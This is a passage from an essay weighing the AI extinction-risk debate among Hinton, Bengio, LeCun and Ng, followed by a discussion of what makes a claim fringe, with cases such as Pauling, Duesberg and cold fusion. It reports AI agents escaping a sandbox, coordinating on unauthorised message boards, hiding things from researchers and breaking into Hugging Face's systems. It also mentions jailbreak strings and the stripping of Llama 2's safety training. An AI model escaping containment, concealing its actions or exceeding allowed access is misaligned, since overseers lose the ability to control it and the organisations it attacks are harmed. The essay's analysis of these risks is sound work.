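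The design is also a proposal for future machines, whereas Hinton and Bengio worry about what companies might build from present ones. For language models, LeCun's remedy in Seoul was fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model not to give dangerous answers. Bengio had already described two ways around this in 2023. Researchers had found that typing a certain string of characters before a request got ChatGPT to answer questions it would normally refuse. For a few hundred dollars, others had removed the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta released while LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

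Both of Bengio's examples involve people who tried to break the protections, so they are much better evidence about misuse than about an AI that turns on its operators unprovoked. They are still evidence that fine-tuning isn't enough, because a model that is safe when the company releases it may not be safe a week later.

LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Jet engines are complicated and could kill hundreds of people at a time, but engineers made them extremely reliable through gradual improvement, without anyone having to prove in advance that flight could be safe. He expects AI to follow the same pattern because its abilities grow gradually in many different areas, which he thinks rules out an AI suddenly appearing with superpowers.

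LeCun's comparison with aviation fits slightly awkwardly with his opposition to slowing down. Regulators certify an engine before it carries passengers, and Bengio, who prefers the comparison with new drugs, asks for much the same when he says that developers should have to demonstrate a system's safety before they fully train or deploy it. LeCun himself includes the condition "with proper safety standards", so the two may disagree more about who should set the standards, and how demanding they should be, than about whether to have them.

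The analogy also assumes that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in a big one. Crash investigators learn from wreckage, and the next plane is safer. People could learn the same way from an AI disaster they survived, including the AI "Chernobyl" that Hinton warned Kennedy about in November 2026, just as they learned a lot from the original, but no one would be left to learn from extinction. If capabilities grow as gradually as LeCun expects, there should be plenty of warnings along the way, and his prediction about pace may be the strongest part of his case.

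But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge. Bengio told the Senate that people could lose control slowly, as organisations hand one decision after another to AI systems to keep up with their competitors. People might come to depend on these systems so much that they wouldn't want to switch them off even if they could. This scenario involves no sudden leap, but Bengio would need a further argument to show that losing control would lead to everyone's death.

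### Ng and the missing path

Ng made his best-known comment on the subject in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that a problem can be conceivable but too far off for anyone to do useful work on it. This was reasonable in 2015, when even Hinton expected human-level AI no earlier than 2070. But the argument depends heavily on human-level AI being far off. If it were close, somebody should probably be working on the risks.

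Ng had earlier objected that the danger was far off, but by 2023 he doubted that it was plausible. A week after Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, he wrote in his newsletter that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful extinction risk (Ng, 2023, *Existential Risk?*). He compared the fears to earlier panics about new technology, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. But he conceded that, unlike those panics, the current wave "has buy-in from prominent scientists". He respected some of those scientists enough to feel an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood them, so he promised to talk to people who believed in the risk and report back.

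Ng posted short recordings of conversations with Bengio and Hinton that June. He and Bengio agreed that a good next step was to spell out concrete scenarios in which AI could do serious harm. He and Hinton agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on warming, and that today's models have some understanding of the world. On that last point Ng sided with Hinton against LeCun, so the two sceptics disagree about what the models can do.

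The conversations did not change Ng's mind about extinction. In December, he told the Senate forum that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on the other side. "I just don't get it", he said, adding that most of the arguments he had heard amounted to "it could happen".

His sample calculation, the one that came out at one in ten million over a century, was an attempt to do better than that. It multiplies three chances:

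- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put this at less than 0.1%.
- The other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it, or to raise the alarm. He put this at less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. He put this at less than 1% too.

The method is good because people have to say which step they disagree with. The same three steps give Hinton's 10% if each is about 46% likely, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1.

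Ng's example for the first step is an AI that is asked to cut carbon emissions and decides to do it by killing people. He thinks today's systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Hinton used nearly the same example in 2026 and conceded nearly the same point about a "really smart" AI. Ng's first step shows that an AI will understand the instruction, but it leaves out Hinton's worry that the AI will put its goal first anyway. It also covers only systems that adopt extermination as part of their goal, whereas the AI in Hinton's account just wants people out of the way.

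The second step has a technical problem. Multiplying probabilities only works if each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If a top AI system goes rogue because of a flaw in the way everybody trains AI, its competitors may well have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be far above 1%. Bengio likes the idea of AI systems that guard against each other, and he suggested to the Senate that several democracies should fund nonprofit laboratories partly for this purpose, but he doesn't assume that the guards will be trustworthy.

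The third step is the hardest for the other side to answer. Ng says that killing everyone within a century would probably mean making the planet uninhabitable, and that governments guard the weapons that might do it. He is also sceptical about AI-designed pathogens. ChatGPT can tell you how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very difficult, and most of the biologists he spoke to seemed to think the same was true of bioweapons. As an early warning sign, he expects drug companies, which have far more resources than terrorists, to produce many cheap new cures before any terrorist can make a plague. One new enzyme system is not enough. A superhuman AI might not need a terrorist's budget, but Hinton and Bengio have said little about how it would kill everyone.

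Ng's calculation also covers only one path to extinction, and the total risk is the sum over all the paths. He recognised this when he suggested similar exercises for other scenarios. His remark that a risk this small would be expected to cause extinction in about a billion years is less helpful, because he treats every century as equally dangerous, whereas the warnings are about the period when AI first overtakes people.

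A disagreement about who has to prove what lies behind the numbers. Ng thinks the people who are worried should show a credible path to extinction, since he can't be expected to prove a negative. Bengio puts the burden on those who dismiss the risk. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) reports that when LeCun dismissed it in the autumn of 2023, Bengio told a reporter that "he doesn't know — nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. Neither rule works for every case. Ng's would let a company go ahead with almost anything unprecedented, and Bengio's, taken literally, would have stopped the first radio broadcast in case hostile aliens were listening. Ng makes the radio comparison himself, but several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, whereas no one was trying to create hostile aliens.

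### The charge of fearmongering

In October 2023, Ng also alleged a commercial motive for the warnings. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (AI that anybody can download and modify) and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that he still wanted "thoughtful regulation".

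Hinton replied on X within days that Ng was calling the extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, a claim he said didn't fit with his leaving Google to speak freely about it. LeCun then told him that he and Bengio were unintentionally helping people who wanted to protect their business by getting open research and freely available models banned. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes both posts. LeCun had separately warned that if the fearmongering succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Bengio agreed in his interview with Business Insider that concentrated power was a serious danger, but ranked it second, after existential risk. He said that governments should listen to independent voices as well as to companies.

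Hinton's data point is a good answer to the claim that everyone who warns of extinction is protecting a business, but Ng hasn't quite made that claim. He told the Senate that some people who promote the fear are sincere, and listed incentives for the rest: big companies can use licensing rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them, nonprofits can raise money to fight imaginary threats, and individuals can collect speaking fees. LeCun said at the time that "lying" was a stronger word than he would use. He accused technology company leaders of exaggerating and of having a "superiority complex", because they thought AI was fine in their own hands but dangerous in everyone else's.

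Ng repeated the charge on Bloomberg TV on September 17, 2026. He said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom to get publicity and shape regulation, and was now doing so again. Ng has worked with both Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so he knows some of the people involved. But Constantin looked into the wave of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation and found imitation rather than coordination. Jensen Huang made a similar accusation that month, which became the headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

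LeCun's latest view of the companies' behaviour is hard to reconcile with Ng's. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and bad for the whole industry. If so, publicity would be a strange motive for the warnings. LeCun instead blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. He calls it "super toxic" and says that its followers inside the AI companies make poor decisions out of paranoia. Ng's view that the companies are too cunning and LeCun's that they are deluded could each be true of different people, but they don't support each other.

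Ng thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology, just as they regulate blenders and electric cars but not electric motors. To him, a rule aimed at large models makes about as much sense as a rule against powerful motors, and he expects it to do the most harm to people who share their work for free. That harm would be serious even if every warning were sincere.

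Bengio replies that a motor doesn't make plans. He wants regulators to examine the most powerful systems before anyone chooses an application for them, because an autonomous AI could be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. He also thinks a regulator should decide whether a company may release such a model openly, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Ng's policy is clearly better if the risk is one in ten million, but if it is one in ten, it would be odd to worry mainly about the effect on open-source software. Arguing about motives is therefore no substitute for arguing about the risk, and people on both sides have interests at stake anyway. Hinton told Egan that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling people that it won't go rogue.

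### Two readings of the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, both sides finally had an incident to argue about. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ma describes it as a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, and Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that unauthorised message boards were central to it. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" to the world.

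LeCun blames the containment rather than the agents. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", called such incidents "totally preventable", and said that many AI companies don't have a basic understanding of cybersecurity. On this reading, July's hack was a failure of management. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly called it the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

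Hinton thinks it was an early case of what he had predicted. At a conference in Las Vegas in August, he called this and similar incidents "somewhat scary" and said that as AI systems get smarter, they will form more complex intentions and get better at escaping control. He doesn't believe people can keep containing them by "just outthinking them".

LeCun and Hinton agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun says that the agents did what people had asked, and Hinton says that AI systems mainly care about achieving the goals people give them. Neither thinks that the agents had developed a hatred of Hugging Face. Hinton's subgoal argument starts from a system doing what it was asked, and the trouble comes from how it pursues the task. LeCun's explanation also doesn't account very well for the concealment that Hinton points to. The researchers had asked for a way to exploit a software flaw,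 and it is hard to see why that would include hiding things from them.

LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have stopped this attack. It is less clear that better sandboxes will keep working. OpenAI added safeguards after July, but in September it disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after those safeguards were in place. Anthropic and Meta also reported over the summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. LeCun could argue that all these companies are careless, but they are among the richest technology companies in the world and have every reason to avoid the embarrassment. If they can't contain their agents now, it is only mildly reassuring that containment is possible in principle. An OpenAI safety researcher whom Forlini mentions shares LeCun's low opinion of the companies' cybersecurity and gives it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great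 harm to the world".

The hack also bears on Ng's calculation. He had told the Senate that when AI makes software flaws easier to find, the advantage lies with the defender, who can fix them. Hinton thinks the attacker only needs to succeed once, while the defender has to succeed every time. The July hack supports Hinton's view, though one successful attack can't show who usually wins. In Ng's second step, other AI systems notice a rogue and raise the alarm, but in this case hundreds of agents cooperated with each other. This isn't quite a test of Ng's claim, because he had competing systems in mind and these agents all came from one company and were working on related tasks. Still, it suggests that his 1% was too low for systems that have a lot in common.

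None of it comes close to showing that AI will kill everyone. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an expert who concludes that what happens inside the leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them". That fairly states what the hack established, and LeCun could agree with it.

### Where the numbers come apart

The table illustrates the disagreement by assuming that extinction by AI takes four steps, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The numbers are invented, chosen so that the first column gives roughly Hinton's 10% and the second gives Ng's one in ten million. None of the four men has endorsed them.

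| Step | Worried | Unworried | Worried ÷ unworried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Its goals conflict with ours | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| People fail to control it | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Everyone dies | 0.45 | 0.02 | 22.5 |
| All four | about 0.1 | 0.0000001 | about 1,000,000 |

The millionfold gap comes from four smaller disagreements that multiply together. The first, over whether superhuman AI will arrive, hardly matters. Even if both sides agreed that it was certain, the gap would shrink only by a factor of about two, and in 2023 LeCun and Bengio gave similar ranges for when it would arrive.

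Goals and control together account for a factor of 25,000. The table can't prove that the real disagreement is about these two steps, since its numbers are invented and others could have been chosen, but the men's own arguments also suggest that it is. LeCun's claims that intelligence brings no wish to dominate and that engineers can fix a machine's objectives are about goals, the second step. His guardrails and better sandboxes, and Ng's watchful AI systems, are about control, the third. Bengio replies directly on goals that nobody knows how to give an AI reliable ones, and Hinton replies on control that people can't go on outthinking it.

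Both estimates depend heavily on the third step, control. If the worried person keeps every other number but accepts the unworried person's 0.001 for that step, their estimate of the risk falls from 10% to about one in 5,000. If the unworried person instead accepts the worried person's 0.5, their estimate rises from one in ten million to one in 20,000.

The last step, from AI escaping control to human extinction, gets the least attention, although Ng has a decent argument there and the other side has mostly offered conjectures. If the worried person fully accepts his argument and gives that step a probability of 0.02, the chance of extinction drops to 0.45%, or about one in 220. The chance that AI arrives, has goals that differ from ours and escapes control stays at 22.5%.

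## What makes a claim fringe?

Whether a claim is fringe depends on how the people who study its subject regard it. Scientists in good standing are often badly wrong, and not all their mistakes are called fringe. If Ng is right and Hinton's 10% estimate is a million times too high, Hinton is badly wrong, but that alone would not make his estimate fringe.

Roughly, a claim is fringe only if it departs from a field's accepted view and nearly all the relevant experts reject it. If a field has no accepted view, no claim in it can be fringe. A claim that 30% of the experts accept isn't fringe, however strongly the other 70% object. And an expert who has never thought about a claim, or who is waiting for better evidence, hasn't rejected it.

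The definition also leaves open whether the claim is true. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues for this neutral use of the word because a theory can have merit without the approval of mainstream scientists. One of her examples is continental drift, which geologists ridiculed for decades before accepting it. She suggests three measures of how fringe a theory is: how absent it is from the field's peer-reviewed journals, how much it relies on anomalies or unconventional readings of the data, and how many scientific norms it breaks, such as the norm that a theory should have a plausible mechanism. The first measure is closest to the definition used here. Reliance on anomalies is less telling, since much celebrated science began that way.

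### Fringe claims and their neighbours

People often use "fringe" and "pseudoscience" interchangeably. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a pseudoscience as a doctrine that falls short of science but whose main proponents present it as scientific, or at least as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He uses a hypothetical biochemist to separate this from ordinary bad science. She is just doing bad science if she runs sloppy experiments on all sorts of subjects, but it becomes pseudoscience if she runs one sloppy experiment after another and always concludes that a certain protein helps muscles contract, which none of her colleagues believe.

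Homeopathy would still be a pseudoscience if half of all doctors prescribed it, although it would no longer be fringe among doctors. A researcher can also defend a fringe claim without practicing pseudoscience, if she is careful, publishes all her data and answers every critic.

A minority opinion is much more respectable than a fringe claim. Most physicists don't accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. But physics journals publish papers on it, and its supporters use the same equations as other physicists. The question of what those equations imply about reality is an open controversy, in which substantial groups of competent physicists hold opposed views and consider each other's work worth answering.

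Speculation goes beyond the available evidence, so experts have little to accept or reject. An astronomer can take seriously the speculation that intelligent life exists elsewhere in the galaxy. But the claim that aliens visited Earth in ancient times and helped build its monuments is fringe, because its supporters say existing evidence already shows this happened and archaeologists overwhelmingly disagree.

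In a manufactured controversy, somebody stages a dispute for the public after the experts have settled the matter. Tobacco companies did this when they sponsored people to deny that smoking causes disease. Hansson says opponents of relativity used the same tactic in the 1930s. It works because newspaper readers see two people with credentials disagreeing, just as they would in an open controversy. Journalists made the problem worse when they gave climate scientists and climate change deniers equal space.

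Ng's charge that companies have stoked fear of extinction for commercial reasons resembles an accusation of manufactured controversy. But a commercial motive doesn't make a controversy manufactured unless experts had already settled the question, which Ng would need to show separately.

### The search for a test of science

Philosophers have put most of their effort into telling science from pseudoscience, which Karl Popper called the demarcation problem. As a young man in Vienna, Popper was struck that measurements during the solar eclipse of 1919 could have disproved Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far the sun would bend starlight. Psychoanalysts seemed to him to take no such risk, since they could explain whatever a patient did. He concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

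Falsifiability is the best-known test and is popular with scientists, but the historian Gordin (2021) argues in *On the Fringe* that it fails. When an instrument's reading differs from what a theory predicts, the theory may be false or the instrument may be broken. If one bad reading were enough to refute a theory, schoolchildren's mistakes in standard experiments would have refuted most of modern science.

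Popper's falsifiability criterion also draws the line in the wrong place. Geologists and evolutionary biologists explain events that nobody can repeat, and much of their work is hard to reduce to yes-or-no tests. Yet a flat-earther passes if he names an observation that would change his mind. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan published a long list of cranks whom the criterion would let in, among them "the-world-is-about-to-enders". A warning that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is falsifiable whether or not there is any evidence for it.

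Laudan thought the problem was uninteresting and probably insoluble, and that people should drop words like "pseudoscience". On this view it is enough to say that creationism is wrong. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied that the problem still deserves attention. He thinks Popper was wrong to rely on a single dimension, and he compares fields by both their empirical knowledge and their theoretical understanding. A science may be weak on one of these, but a field with little of either, such as astrology, probably isn't a science at all. Boudry, in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, distinguishes exposing counterfeits of science from the merely territorial job of marking where science ends and, say, philosophy begins. He adds that philosophers increasingly agree there is no "silver bullet" for the task.

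Hansson has a more practical reason for keeping the word "pseudoscience". A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will listen to her colleagues and probably change her mind, whereas a typical creationist avoids the crucial objections and has ready-made ways to explain them away. Having different words for what they are doing is useful because ordinary scientific argument works on the palaeontologist but has little effect on the creationist. This seems right, and it suggests that you can learn more from how people respond to criticism than from whether their theory is falsifiable in principle.

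Hansson finds that philosophers disagree almost completely about what the general test for science should be, yet hardly any academics doubt that astrology, homeopathy and creationism are not science. Gordin explains this by saying that people build each test from particular cases. Popper, for example, designed his to exclude psychoanalysis and Marxism, so it is unsurprising that it does. Gordin also thinks that separating science from non-science is unavoidable, because scientists have limited time and must decide what to ignore.

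If Gordin is right, tests developed from cases like astrology and creationism may work badly on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built yet. In 2023 Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen suggested that a claim is scientific to the extent that other researchers can freely use and check it. Oddly, secret company research would then be pseudoscience even if it were flawless, including a good deal of what AI companies have learned about their own models.

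### When standing and method come apart

The criteria for calling a claim fringe are either social or epistemic. Social criteria concern how many relevant experts reject the claim, whether the field's journals publish it and whether opponents respond to it. Epistemic criteria concern how its supporters argue, test their ideas and correct their mistakes. Popper disliked social criteria. When Thomas Kuhn proposed that science is distinguished by the everyday puzzle-solving its practitioners do within an accepted theory, Popper complained that Kuhn was replacing a rational criterion with "a sociological one".

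Social criteria are nevertheless much easier for an outsider to apply, since a senator can count how many physicists accept a claim without understanding the physics. The two kinds of criteria usually, but not always, give the same answer, because experts tend to reject claims whose supporters argue badly.

Research on the foundations of quantum theory had poor standing for long periods, when most physicists thought they should calculate and leave the strange interpretations alone. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, describe this area as "marshy ground" between the mainstream and the fringe. Journals wrongly dismissed the work of David Bohm, a physicist who had offered an alternative interpretation. The historian David Kaiser has since argued that people working in this area contributed a lot to quantum computing and cryptography.

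Biologists in the Soviet Union under Stalin agreed on Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt, and those who didn't support it risked being sent to a labour camp. Counting Soviet biologists would have shown that Lysenko was in the mainstream. The pressure to agree was milder when the US National Academy of Sciences reported on the biological effects of radiation in 1956. Leading geneticists disagreed strongly about safe doses but presented themselves as united, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

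Publication in a journal can also mislead, because people whom mainstream physicists ignore have founded their own journals. They also have their own site for papers, viXra, named by spelling arXiv, the main physics site, backwards. Collins and his colleagues say that most of the papers arXiv rejects look just like ordinary ones. The relevant test is whether the journals that specialists read will publish the claim.

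Silence from opponents is ambiguous too. When physicists announced the detection of gravitational waves in 2016, at least two papers disputing the result appeared on viXra within days, and mainstream physicists mostly ignored such objections. Collins had earlier asked some gravitational-wave researchers why they had ignored another hostile paper, and their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal. These shortcuts work well for people who know the field, but a newcomer who used them would ignore nearly everything.

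Experts sometimes answer a claim they don't take seriously. In the early 1980s, expert witnesses testified in an Arkansas court that creationism wasn't science. They did so because the state wanted schools to teach it. A reply is better evidence that a claim isn't fringe when the critic accepts that it could be right and says what would change their mind.

### What a consensus is worth

Since "fringe" describes what experts think, people may wonder why they should care about it when they want to know what is true. The usual answer is that experts who nearly all reject a claim probably have good reasons. Whether they do depends on how they came to agree. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions that make this likely:

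- The experts mean the same thing by their main terms and share basic standards of evidence.
- Different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way.
- The group is socially diverse, so that no common interest or prejudice explains the agreement.

Each condition rules out a different kind of misleading agreement. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations population conference adopted a joint document, but its key terms, such as "reproductive rights", were vague enough that governments could interpret them differently. Or suppose that studies of cells, animals and human populations all found that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies paid for every one. Although the evidence is varied, a sensible person would wait for someone else to check it because all the funding came from the tobacco industry.

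Miller's conditions also apply to an agreement that a claim is false. If AI researchers overwhelmingly told a pollster that "extinction risk" was nonsense, it would matter a great deal whether they were rejecting the possibility of extinction, the estimated size of the risk or the predicted date. It would also matter whether most of them worked for companies that sell AI.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on how a community reaches its conclusions. She asks whether its members differ in background and outlook, whether they have tried different methods, whether dissenters have had a fair hearing and whether the community can criticise itself. Miller used to object that a good process can produce a bad result, but he later treated the two approaches as complementary (Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*). That seems sensible, because an outsider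 can seldom judge the result except by looking at the process.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon raises a more worrying objection. She argues from historical cases that unrelated biases sometimes happen to push scientists in the same direction. One researcher might like a theory because it is simple, another because it suits her politics, and a third because his teacher believed it. Even a diverse group could then agree by accident. Miller's conditions make this less likely but can't rule it out.

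Advisers can be honest and still agree on something that is wrong. Early in 2020 the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in Britain. Two parliamentary committees later blamed "a degree of groupthink" and criticised ministers for not questioning the advice.

A consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that a scientific claim is safe from future revision when at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. He doesn't want scientists to aim for 95%, because they might reach it by pressing dissenters to keep quiet. Unanimity should even arouse some suspicion, since a few people in a free community will usually remain unpersuaded by good evidence.

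Nearly all the relevant scientists hold that HIV causes AIDS, and the few who disagree haven't made the others reconsider. Gradowski counts Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate known for discovering HIV, among the proponents of theories that AIDS isn't caused by a virus. If she is right about him, a claim can be fringe even when a founder of the field supports it.

### Whom to count

A 95% threshold cannot be applied until somebody decides whose opinions to count. Suppose a field has 5,000 researchers, of whom 100 specialise in the disputed question. If 60 of the specialists and 98 of the other 4,900 researchers accept a claim, it has majority support among specialists but only about 3% support in the field as a whole. Measured across the whole field, the claim looks fringe if the rest have rejected it.

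Specialists' greater knowledge is a good reason to prefer their opinions, but they also chose their speciality, and people who think a subject is empty rarely spend their careers on it. Asking only parapsychologists about telepathy would therefore give a result that favours telepathy. Surveys of AI safety researchers may have a similar bias, since people who consider the danger absurd are unlikely to join the field. AI researchers as a whole have less of this bias, but most of them may never have studied the arguments. When the two groups disagree, reporting both figures is better than averaging them.

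Choosing which experts to ask is harder still when a claim crosses fields, and no profession covers every step from training a neural network to human extinction. Machine learning researchers may be the right people to ask how capable AI will become and what goals its training will give it. Whether operators can contain it is partly a question for computer security experts. Biologists know more about engineered pandemics, and political scientists know more about whether governments would react in time.

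Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make judgments outside their own field. For example, in May 2020 Israel's National Security Council set up a panel to advise on how to exit the coronavirus crisis, and most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health. By the same standard, Hinton trespasses when he talks about viruses, and LeCun when he predicts how societies will govern AI. Ng at least consulted biologists. Miller notes that crossing boundaries between fields can be fruitful, so trespassing is a reason to be cautious about what experts say but not to ignore them.

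Experts can also be wrong about questions close to their own field. After radioactive fallout landed on the hills of Cumbria in 1986, scientists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the grazing land and its lambs would soon fall. Their predictions repeatedly failed because their model came from clay soils, which lock caesium in place, while Cumbria has acid peat, where plants continue to take it up. The scientists understood radioactivity well but had applied their knowledge to the wrong soil. Someone who understands today's neural networks may make the same kind of mistake about future ones, by being either too alarmed or too calm.

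One way around the problem is to break the claim into steps and ask each group of experts about the steps in its own field. The computer science steps might turn out to be ordinary and the biology steps fringe. It would then be misleading to call the whole claim fringe or mainstream without mentioning the difference.

Counting the experts who reject a claim also requires care when the claim is about a probability. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 2% expects humanity to survive, so a careless pollster might list her as a sceptic. But she may well think that a 2% risk is far too high to accept and that governments should act, which is much closer to Hinton's view than to Ng's.

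### A five-part test

Any one of these measures can mislead, so it is safer to look at five together:

- The share of specialists who reject the claim. Vickers's 95%, turned around to measure rejection, is a reasonable line, provided that the specialists come from all the fields involved and have considered the claim.
- Division among the leaders. If the people who made a field's main discoveries disagree, the claim has at least some highly competent support.
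- Uptake by institutions, such as universities, academies and official scientific bodies. A research programme counts for more than a press release, and an institution under political pressure counts for little.
- Engagement by opponents. They should answer the best version of the argument and say what would change their minds.
- Quality of method. Supporters should separate observation from conjecture, state their claims clearly enough for others to test, and correct their mistakes.

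Of these five criteria, only the share of specialists who accept a claim decides whether it is fringe, because that is what the word means. Where nobody has properly counted them, the leaders, institutions and opponents provide indirect evidence of that share. Quality of method does not affect whether a claim is fringe, but it helps determine whether the claim is pseudoscience and whether it deserves attention despite being unpopular.

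The split among the pioneers directly answers the question about leaders. It is also some evidence of engagement, since leaders who argue in public are engaging with each other to some extent, as Ng did when he recorded his conversations with Bengio and Hinton. The effect on institutions is indirect. Official bodies like to appoint famous people, so Bengio's leadership of an international report is not wholly independent evidence.

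The split is much weaker evidence about the share of specialists who reject the warnings. Two laureates could still have 95% of a field of thousands against them. But leaders train students and their colleagues read their work, so a split among them makes near-total rejection somewhat less likely.

Winning a Nobel Prize doesn't improve a scientist's methods or arguments. Hansson lists seven warning signs of pseudoscience in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the first is belief in authority, which means holding that certain people have a special ability to tell what is true and that others must accept their judgment. People who believe in extinction risk only because Hinton does would be showing that sign, as would people who dismiss it only because LeCun does.

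## Did past fringe claims split the leaders of their fields?

Many fringe claims have had the support of a Nobel laureate, but far fewer have divided the leaders of the field that has to judge them. In several famous cases where the leaders did divide, the claim wasn't really fringe, or was fringe only in some countries. Psychical research is an exception, because it attracted many leading scientists and still failed to establish its claims.

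### Pauling and Duesberg

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining how atoms bond. In the 1970s he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron gave 100 patients with advanced cancer 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day and compared them with 1,000 patients from the same hospital who hadn't had it. They reported that the treated patients lived three to four times as long. But Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nobelists Gone Wild*, a chapter on laureates with odd beliefs, that Pauling and Cameron had not matched the two groups by age, stage of cancer or general condition. The treated patients may have lived longer because they were healthier to begin with.

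The Mayo Clinic then ran three double-blind trials of the vitamin and found no benefit. Pauling objected to the first because most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their immune systems. The trial published in 1985 therefore used patients who had not had chemotherapy, and the vitamin still didn't help. Pauling dismissed that result as well. Few respected cancer specialists sided with him, although specialists took him seriously enough to spend years testing his idea.

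Pauling was a chemist who had moved into medicine. Peter Duesberg is a harder case because he was an expert on the kind of virus he was wrong about. He was a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and he had helped find the first cancer-causing gene in a retrovirus, the family of viruses that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued in *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, an early treatment for it.

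Virologists answered Duesberg in detail, and nearly all of them rejected his view. Their case became much stronger in 1996, when doctors began to combine several drugs that attack HIV. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 40% the following year, which is hard to explain if the virus does nothing. Duesberg still held to his view, and in 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa put him on an advisory panel. Mbeki's government was holding back antiretroviral drugs at the time, and researchers have since blamed that delay for hundreds of thousands of deaths.

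Duesberg's most famous ally was Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing PCR, a method of copying DNA. Gradowski counts Luc Montagnier among those who deny that a virus causes AIDS. Lilienfeld and colleagues write that Montagnier promoted diet and other untested remedies for AIDS in a film by people who deny the role of HIV, but they don't say that he denied it himself. If he didn't, Duesberg had less support from the field's leaders than Gradowski's list suggests.

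### Cold fusion

Cold fusion had more distinguished supporters. On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop flask. They had run a current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode, and the flask gave off more heat than they could otherwise explain. They attributed the excess heat to deuterium nuclei fusing inside the metal.

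Fleischmann was a leading electrochemist and a Fellow of the Royal Society. Julian Schwinger, who had shared the 1965 Nobel Prize for the quantum theory of light and electrons, started working on an explanation. Willis Lamb, another physics laureate, did the same. According to *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of the episode, both men sent their ideas to Norman Ramsey while he was helping to lead the US government's review.

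Most nuclear physicists thought cold fusion was impossible. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) explains why. Nuclei repel each other and must come extremely close before they fuse. In an ordinary deuterium molecule, they are so far apart that a quantity with the mass of the Sun would produce about one fusion a year, and in palladium they are more than twice as far apart. Fusion should also produce about a trillion new atoms of helium or tritium per second for each watt of heat, and nobody found anything like that many. On the evening of the announcement, a nuclear physicist at Caltech told his colleague David Goodstein that if the claim were true, "they'd both be dead" from the radiation.

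Five weeks later, the American Physical Society met in Baltimore. In the 40 papers on the subject, speakers doubted, questioned or ridiculed the claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims*. A University of Utah official complained that physicists were protecting their own fusion budgets. But the most damaging talk came from a chemist, Nathan Lewis, who had tried and failed to reproduce the experiment. He also found that Pons and Fleischmann had based their figure for excess energy on hypothetical numbers rather than measurements. More than half of the audience of about 2,000 left when he finished, with 16 speakers still to come.

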